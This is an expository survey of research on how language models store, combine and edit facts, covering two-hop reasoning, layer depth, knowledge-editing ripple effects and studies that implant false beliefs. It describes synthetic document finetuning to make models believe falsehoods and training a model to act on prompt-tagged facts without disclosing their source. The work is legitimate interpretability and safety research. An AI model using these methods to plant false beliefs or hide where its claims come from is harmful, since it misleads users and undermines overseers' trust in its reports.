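A transformer's layers run in a fixed order. If the weights that map Russ to Hay are in layer 20 and those that map Hay to Showing are in layer 10, the model identifies Hay too late to look up her birthplace. Balesni and colleagues point out that layer order cannot fully explain their results. If each fact were stored in a single random layer, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, and the models should have scored about 50 per cent.

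They also tried to force the right order by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into layers 12 to 24. The model still performed close to chance. They suggest that the model learns to represent Hay as an answer, in a form that may not work as the starting point for another lookup. Zhang and colleagues later gave a similar explanation.

*Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) tested how layer depth matters by combining new facts with ones that the 32-layer model *OLMo-7B* already knew. Some questions required the new fact in the first step of reasoning. For example, the model learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo and had to say what language people in his city speak. Other questions required it in the second step, as when the model learned that John Doe is the mayor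 of Tokyo and had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple.

Feng and colleagues divide the components involved into three groups. Informative components store the new fact as changes to their weights. Upstream components process the prompt and give the informative components a suitable input, such as a representation of John Doe. Downstream components turn the output, such as Tokyo, into the final answer. To find informative components, the researchers estimated how much the answer would improve if they replaced a single component's weights in the original model with the newly trained ones.

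When the new fact came first, the informative components were mostly MLPs in the early and middle layers, at the person's name. When it came second, they were mainly in the late layers, at the last token. The researchers tested this by freezing some layers while the model learned the facts. The table shows the average rank of the correct two-hop answer among the possible answers (0 is best).

| Layers that could not change | New fact first | New fact second |
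|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no learning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

Except in the last row, the model recalled the new facts perfectly when asked about them directly. A model can therefore know a fact but be unable to use it in one position in a chain because the fact is stored at the wrong depth. Ordinary training seems to store a fact in both early and late layers, which lets the model use it in either position. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) similarly distinguishes "active" facts, which a model can use to infer other facts, from "inert" facts, which it can only recall.

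These results weaken the test of layer order by Balesni and colleagues, who stored the second facts in layers 12 to 24. In *OLMo-7B*, facts stored only in the first 24 layers worked poorly as a second step. The two models may differ, but storing the second facts in the last eight layers would be a fairer test.

Feng and colleagues' results also limit Zhang and colleagues' claim about the second step. The model could to some extent use the fact about the mayor of Tokyo as a second step, even though that fact was new and had never been part of a chain. However, average rank, which was 1.80 here, is a more lenient measure than exact-answer accuracy, and success depended on the learning rate. A model trained on varied text may also have learned a more general way to look up facts about cities.

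Further experiments suggest how a model acquires this ability. Feng and colleagues assigned an animal to each city and invented two relations, "dax" and "wug". If a person "dax" Tokyo, and Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then the person "wug" the tiger. Models that learned the "dax" facts before or together with the "wug" statements could later draw the same inference about new people, while models that learned all the "wug" statements first did much worse. The researchers propose that a model that has already learned a fact can learn a statement that follows from it by learning to extract the fact from its weights.

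They then added the weight changes from learning the "wug" statements to a model that had learned different "dax" facts. The average rank of the statements that followed from those facts improved from 9.13 to 1.13. Changes from a model that had learned the "wug" statements without the facts improved it only to 8.38. The model had therefore learned something about combining facts that also worked for other facts, unlike the associations in Karmim and colleagues' models.

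Token position matters as well as depth. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* reports that a model can retrieve a newly learned fact while processing the name of the person or thing the fact is about, or later, at the last token. Sometimes either route is enough, but sometimes the model needs both.

A model may not work through the steps of a longer chain in layer order. In four-hop questions, Liu and colleagues could often read the final answer from the activations at an earlier layer than the first bridge. They suggest that the model recalls many related facts at once and then selects among them. They found no such reversal in two-hop questions. Also, being able to read an answer from the activations does not show that the model is using it.

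### A shared workspace for intermediate results

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a common format that could carry the result of one step to the next. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that specialised processes in the brain share information through a common workspace.

For each word in the model's vocabulary and each layer, the researchers found the direction in the activations that most directly makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later. They averaged the effect over a thousand texts so that it would not depend on any one context. They use the name J-space for the set of activations made up of a few of these directions. The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations.

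When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" was active in its middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps worked on 70 per cent of 50 two-hop questions in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and on 54 per cent in Haiku 4.5. They took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answers themselves, so the direction for "ant" probably did not change the answer by also encoding the number 6.

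The model could also use the same direction to look up several different facts. Replacing "France" with "China" in the J-space made the model give China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, this worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the replacement. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

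Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, over a wide range of layers, reduced accuracy on the two-hop questions almost to zero. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions hardly changed. But the removal also greatly reduced scores on open trivia questions, so the J-space is needed for more than combining facts.

These experiments are good evidence for a shared format in which one step of a computation can pass its result to many others. Zhang and colleagues' standard model seemed to lack such a format for facts that had never been a second step. But the experiments do not show that the workspace connects separate stores, because a network with one store would also need to pass "spider" from the first lookup to the second. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that the processing outside the J-space consists of clearly separate modules. The experiments also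 used real facts, so nobody can tell whether the model learned them separately.

An investigator could apply the method to facts that a model is known to have learned separately. After training the model on Russ and Hay, the investigator could ask it for the birthplace of Russ's spouse and check whether "Hay" appears in the J-space. If "Hay" doesn't appear, the first step has failed. If it appears but the model can't answer, the second step cannot use it. The investigator could also insert the direction for "Hay" and see whether the model answers "Showing".

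Balesni and colleagues tried something similar during training by rewarding Llama 3 8B for representing the bridge at layer 10. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, so the first step may have been part of the problem in their experiment.

### Separating layer order from context

A low two-hop score has several possible causes besides context gating. A network with no gates could also score low because the second fact is stored in layers that run too early, or because its upper layers have never used that fact as a second step. Changing the format or language of the question would not necessarily help in either case.

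To test for gating, a researcher could vary only the context in which the model learns each fact. Matched pairs would contain two facts from quizzes or two from prose, and mixed pairs would contain one from each. The researcher would ask the two-hop questions in both formats and compare each score with the score that recall of the individual facts would allow. Suppose this baseline is 72 per cent for every type of pair. If matched pairs score 40 per cent and mixed pairs 10 per cent, context affects combination. If both score 10 per cent, the model has a general difficulty combining facts, unrelated to context.

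The test requires a model that can combine at least some matched pairs, which rules out training like that in Balesni and colleagues' main experiment. Small models trained on chains, as in Zhang and colleagues' study, would be more suitable.

A clear difference between matched and mixed pairs could still come from depth, if the model stored facts learned from quizzes in later layers than facts learned from prose. To test this, the investigator could put the prose fact first in half of the mixed pairs and the quiz fact first in the other half. If depth were the cause, one order should work much better than the other, whereas gating by context should impair both. The investigator could then activate the parts of the model that normally respond only to prose while it answers a question in quiz format. If this let the model use the prose fact, a gate had been preventing it from doing so.

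## Changing one fact and following its consequences

A model that can combine two facts may still keep its old conclusions when one of the facts changes. Suppose a researcher edits a model so that it names Lyon as the capital of France. If the model then places the French parliament in Lyon, the edit has changed at least one conclusion that depends on it. If the model still places the parliament in Paris, the new fact may be confined to one part of the network, but several more ordinary explanations need to be ruled out.

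### The procedure

The investigator first decides what the change implies. Stating only that Lyon is the capital of France, for example, doesn't establish whether the Louvre has moved there too. A short story can specify such details, such as that the government and parliament moved to Lyon but the museums stayed in Paris. The investigator then writes all the questions and records the model's answers before making the change.

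| What to test | Example | Right answer after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | "The capital of France is" | Lyon |
| Paraphrases | "Which city serves as France's capital?" | Lyon |
| Other contexts | The same question as multiple choice, or in Swahili | Lyon |
| Implications | "Which river flows through the French capital?" | The Rhône or the Saône |
| Decisions | "Plan a trip to deliver a letter to the French parliament." | A trip to Lyon |
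| Facts that should stay put | "Where is the Louvre?" "What is the capital of Japan?" | Paris; Tokyo |

As with any two-hop question, a failure on an implication means little unless the model can state both required facts in the same context. Here those facts are the new capital and the river that flows through Lyon. Wrong answers are also worth recording, because "the Seine" suggests that the model still uses the old fact, while "the Danube" suggests that the change damaged something.

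The simplest way to change the fact is to state it in the prompt. This doesn't change the weights, so it can't show how they store knowledge, but it shows whether the model can draw the consequences of a fact it is given. A targeted weight edit, such as MEMIT, alters only a few matrices. Synthetic document finetuning trains the model on thousands of invented articles, reports and textbook passages that take the fact for granted. It can change weights throughout the network.

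### Ripples from an edit

Early tests of editing methods checked little more than the first two rows of the table and some unrelated facts. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, added the consequences, which they call ripple effects. One of their edits gives the musician Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The edited model should then

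- name Prince as a sibling of Carminowe (logical generalisation);
- include Carminowe's profession among those of Prince's siblings (compositionality I);
- name Carminowe as a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who was Prince (compositionality II);
- give the same answer for "Prince Roger Nelson" (subject aliasing);
- still name Tyka Nelson as Prince's sister (preservation);
- leave Prince's mother unchanged (relation specificity).

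They scored only edits that had worked on the direct question, and only test questions the model had answered correctly before the edit. Even so, three methods of weight editing averaged between 38 and 66 per cent across the models. The edits nearly always carried over to other names for the subject, but often failed to carry over to logical consequences. One method, applied to GPT-J, got 53.8 per cent of the logical generalisations right for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 per cent for popular ones, about which a model has many more related facts to update.

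Stating the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked much better than editing the weights. On the random subjects, it raised the average for a seven-billion-parameter Llama model from 48.7 to 82.5 per cent. So the model could draw many of the consequences it missed after a weight edit.

Most of the errors behind the low scores look more like damage from the edit or a breakdown in inference than evidence of isolated facts. If the edit had left a second copy of a fact untouched, the model would produce its original answer. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures for each of three models after a weight edit and found the original answer in only 20 to 27 per cent of them. In the others, the model gave no answer or produced something wrong or irrelevant.

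Later studies looked for what determines how far an edit spreads. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) examined whether similar gradients for the edited fact and a related fact indicate that the edit will reach the related one. This gradient measure is close to the one Blum and colleagues used for languages. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes unwanted changes to correlations between facts in the model's internal representations, which need not follow any relation people would recognise. *ChainEdit* (2025) still described logical generalisation as the hardest of the six criteria.

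Scores from different methods are hard to compare because each method succeeds on different edits. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) ran the test on 100 edits with several models, including some that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Depending on the model and method, the edited model answered the direct question correctly for between 18 and 99 edits, and only those edits counted towards the other scores. A method that succeeds only on easy edits could therefore appear to be the best at carrying a change through to its consequences. Comparing methods only on the edits that all of them made successfully would avoid this problem.

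### How deeply a model believes an implanted fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) give the most thorough comparison of the three ways to change a fact. They tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false facts, one at a time. Some were events dated just before or just after the end of the model's training data. Others were subtle technical errors, such as the claim that children dream in black and white. The rest, which they call egregious, included the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

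For each fact, the researchers wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and the researchers kept the most effective. For weight editing, they split the description into single statements and applied AlphaEdit, a recent method. For synthetic document finetuning, they generated 40,000 varied documents and mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

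They then measured what they call belief depth, which has three parts. The first, generality, is whether the model uses the fact where it is only indirectly relevant. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use that temperature when writing oven software (a downstream task), consider it when advising on safety in a commercial bakery (a causal implication), and allow for faster wear when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget (a Fermi estimate, or rough calculation from several assumptions).

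Prompting and document finetuning did well on all three kinds of question, except that egregious facts had less influence on downstream tasks. AlphaEdit did poorly, and applying more rewordings of each statement didn't consistently help. This is partly because AlphaEdit links the model's representation of a subject to a new answer, which suits "the capital of France" better than a story with many parts. Slocum and colleagues found that long subjects and intervening context interfered with that link.

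The judge that scored the answers skipped ambiguous ones, which can make a belief look stronger than it is. If four answers out of ten fit the false fact, one fits the truth and five are ambiguous, the reported rate is 80 per cent, although the model clearly used the false fact in only 40 per cent of its answers.

Prompting and document finetuning gave different results in the second part, which tested robustness. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the false fact, while models finetuned on documents mostly defended it. More reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason, changed sides partway through its reasoning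 in at most 10 per cent of cases.

The third part concerns internal representation, and the outcome depended on the probe. A truth probe trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified the implanted fact as true and the original one as false, whether the model had been prompted or finetuned. A prompt alone can therefore reverse a probe's classification, as in the experiments of Lampinen and colleagues.

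The researchers therefore built a stricter test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained each probe to tell true from false on 59 of the 60 facts, then tested it on the one left out. Because some of the implanted facts were true, a probe could not succeed just by detecting traces of synthetic training. After document finetuning, the probes still identified most of the false facts, but they missed all of those dated after the training data ended and three of the five dated just before.

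### Why implausible facts stay brittle

The model trained to treat the inverse cube law as true used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Training had displaced the old knowledge in problem solving, but the model could still use that knowledge to criticise the text.

The more plausible a false fact was to the original model, the better the implant worked. The probability the model gave to the false option in multiple choice accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in implant success between facts on most measures. Egregious facts also needed more documents, and more varied ones. When the researchers warned in every document that its contents were false, belief fell only for egregious facts.

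The model's belief in an inverse cube law of gravity is probably brittle because the law contradicts much else that the model has learned, including equations, planetary orbits and the history of physics. The training documents change some of this knowledge, but the model can use the rest to reject the law when questioned critically. A false report about a golfer's decision contradicts little else. If this explanation is right, the brittleness depends on connections between facts, and a model that stored every fact in isolation would accept the false law as easily as the golf report.

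A probe might detect an implanted fact even if the model believes it. Slocum and colleagues examined one of the stricter probes and found that it relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents contained many more words such as "surprising" than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have been responding to this difference.

One variation comes close to deliberately creating a context gate. The researchers trained a model on conversations whose system prompt listed the false facts and told the model to pretend they were true. Without that prompt, the model showed no belief in them. The researchers suggest that the training changed a part of the model that handles role-play and left its ordinary knowledge unchanged. They inferred this from the model's behaviour, and a mask search could test whether the two are separate.

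### Passing the tests without storing the fact

These tests do not show that a fact is in the weights, because a model can also act on a fact given in its prompt. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026), a single model, Qwen3-8B, learned to treat statements inside a special tag in its prompt as true. The researchers trained it on synthetic documents about many false facts, placing the relevant fact in the tag before each document, and then tested it with facts it had never seen. They counted an answer as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate of belief was 9 per cent for the original model, 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000.

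This model did nearly as well on causal implications and Fermi estimates as separate models that had each learned one fact from 10,000 documents, except on facts dated after the end of its training data. It was weaker when the user pushed back. The researchers also used a lens, based on the work of Gurnee and colleagues, to identify which words the activations point towards. Words such as "false" and "wrong" were prominent in the original model but hardly appeared in this one when the tag held a false fact.

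The model used the tested facts widely and without signs of internal doubt, even though its weights could not have held them. Generality therefore measures how available a fact is to the model's reasoning, regardless of its source. To study storage, an investigator has to change the fact in the weights and keep it out of the prompt.

Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model directly for answering as if the fact were true without mentioning the tag. This raised its belief rate further, but they warn that the model may only have learned to avoid mentioning the fact's source. A measure of belief is weaker evidence of belief once a model has been trained to score well on it.

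### Whether knowing related facts protects a fact

Researchers can also study a fact's connections without changing the fact. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly 30 times out of 30 and added misleading context, which reduced accuracy to 33.8 per cent. For example, the model reliably named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis after reading that six other AI agents had given that answer.

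They propose that a belief is more stable if the model also knows the facts around it. For each of 2,000 target facts, they collected about eight neighbours, including things one would need to know first, logical implications and facts on the same theme. Their Neighbor-Consistency Belief score is

NCB = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m),

where p is the share of the model's answers to the target question that are correct, and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for the m neighbours. The second factor is a geometric mean, which penalises gaps more than an ordinary average does. If a model always gets the target right and gets three neighbours right 90, 80 and 10 per cent of the time, its score is (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.42. With 60 per cent on each neighbour, the ordinary average is the same but the score is 0.60. One neighbour that the model never gets right reduces the score to zero.

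In one kind of stress test, other agents gave a wrong answer or discussed true facts about the wrong person. In the other, similar material came from sources ranging from social media posts to academic papers. Xu and colleagues considered only facts on which the model's answers had been perfectly consistent, and compared the highest-scoring 35 per cent with the lowest-scoring 35 per cent.

| Model | Drop under peer pressure, high NCB | Drop under peer pressure, low NCB |
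|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.7% | 28.3% |

Misleading sources produced a similar gap. The gap showed no clear trend with model size, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Asking the model to reconsider its answer usually helped, while asking it to reason before answering sometimes made the drop larger.

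The score thus predicts stability better than repeating the question does. But it measures whether a model has stored several related facts, not whether those facts are connected in the network. A model could store Viana's career as eight unconnected facts and still score 1. An investigator could test for connections by changing the target fact and checking which neighbours change with it. The test would have to leave out neighbours that share only a theme with the target, since those should not change.

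Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-32B on 100 facts it had not known. Their method, structure-aware training, starts from a copy of the model that has learned the answers from reworded questions. A second copy, given related or irrelevant text before each question, then learns to match the answer probabilities that the first copy gives for the question alone.

| Training | Accuracy without pressure | With peer pressure | With misleading sources |
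|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded questions and answers | 92.4% | 20.1% | 41.6% |
| Questions based on supporting evidence | 85.4% | 31.0% | 35.7% |
| Structure-aware training | 93.0% | 58.1% | 63.0% |

This is a large gain in stability across contexts, but it does not show better integration. The training rewards the model for keeping its answer whatever the surrounding text, and does not require its answers to related questions to fit the new fact. A model trained this way might also keep giving a wrong answer when the text contains a valid correction.

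### Comparing an implanted fact with a known one

A model may do poorly on questions about the implications of a changed fact only because it is bad at inference. To check this, an investigator can ask the same kinds of questions about a fact the model learned in its original training. Brazil is a good comparison for the France and Lyon example because it actually moved its capital from a larger and more famous city. The scores below are invented.

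| Question | France: Lyon (implanted) | Brazil: Brasília (already known) |
|---|---|---|
| Name the capital | 95% | 95% |
| Name the city where foreign ambassadors work | 57% | 90% |
| Estimate the number of schools in the capital | 38% | 42% |

The model does almost as badly on the school estimate for Brasília as it does in the first column, so most of that failure comes from a general weakness at estimates. The school estimate looks like the clearest sign of isolation only if the first column is read alone. The ambassador question still needs explaining, because the model can answer it for Brazil but often cannot for France.

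Researchers should also ask the original model both questions with the Lyon story in its prompt. If it then answers the question about ambassadors correctly 88 per cent of the time, it can draw the inference, and the 31-point shortfall arises when the fact has to come from the altered weights.

The Brazilian score may also reflect a shortcut, because many texts say directly that embassies are in Brasília. Likewise, an answer of "Paris" to the French question might come from a separate memory about embassies that the edit would not be expected to change. The investigator could therefore implant a third fact, the capital of an invented country, using the same number and kind of documents. If the model answered the ambassador question correctly 85 per cent of the time for that country, old knowledge about Paris would be the likely obstacle in the French case. If it scored 57 per cent there too,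 the problem would be how the model uses newly trained facts in general.

### Missed copies and new copies

A targeted edit can make a network's knowledge look more divided than it is. If the network still answers "Paris" in multiple choice after an edit made through sentence completion, it may hold a task-specific copy of the fact, of the kind Elhelo and colleagues describe. But the edit may have changed only how sentence completion retrieves a shared copy, or added a signal that overrides the answer only in sentence completions. Editing at several depths and through several formats would help distinguish these explanations, since an edit that reached a shared copy would change the answer in every format.

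Finetuning on documents has the opposite problem. Tens of thousands of articles, textbook passages and reports present the fact in many contexts and often spell out its consequences. A network with isolated compartments could learn a separate copy of the fact in each one and pass every test. The investigator would then mistake agreement created by the training for integration.

In one experiment, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts had generated them. More variety hardly changed performance on direct questions but greatly improved it on indirect ones. They conclude that varied documents force the model to integrate the fact with its other knowledge. But varied documents also state more of the fact's consequences directly, so the model may have had less to infer.

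Finetuning can also make a model bring up a fact where it isn't relevant. After training on documents about the approval of the drug Relyvrio, a model mentioned the drug when asked how regulators generally assess treatments for rare neurological diseases. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data and starting each synthetic document with a fixed marker reduced this but didn't eliminate it. Sutradhar and Roger also report that models finetuned on a single fact became worse at telling real people and places from invented ones. The procedure needs the questions about the Louvre and Japan because, without them, a model that mentions Lyon in every answer about France would seem to apply the new fact widely.

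The remedy is to keep some contexts and consequences out of the training documents. Slocum and colleagues did this for languages by training only on English documents, and the models expressed the false facts about as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Training on English documents could not have stored a separate Spanish copy of the facts, so the Spanish answers must have depended on something that the English training changed. This is evidence against strict separation by language, at least for a fact that appears in 40,000 training documents. A fact that appears only a couple of times in English might not carry over as well.

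To test whether the model can infer consequences it wasn't trained on, the investigator can remove any documents that mention, say, ambassadors or the parliament, then ask about those topics. Another test is to undo the change in one format. After finetuning has made the model name Lyon as the capital in every format, a brief round of training on sentence completions alone could restore "Paris". If the multiple-choice answers and the location of the parliament also returned to Paris, the formats would share something that this training altered. If they remained Lyon, the finetuning had probably stored several copies of the fact, or the second round had changed only a route to it.
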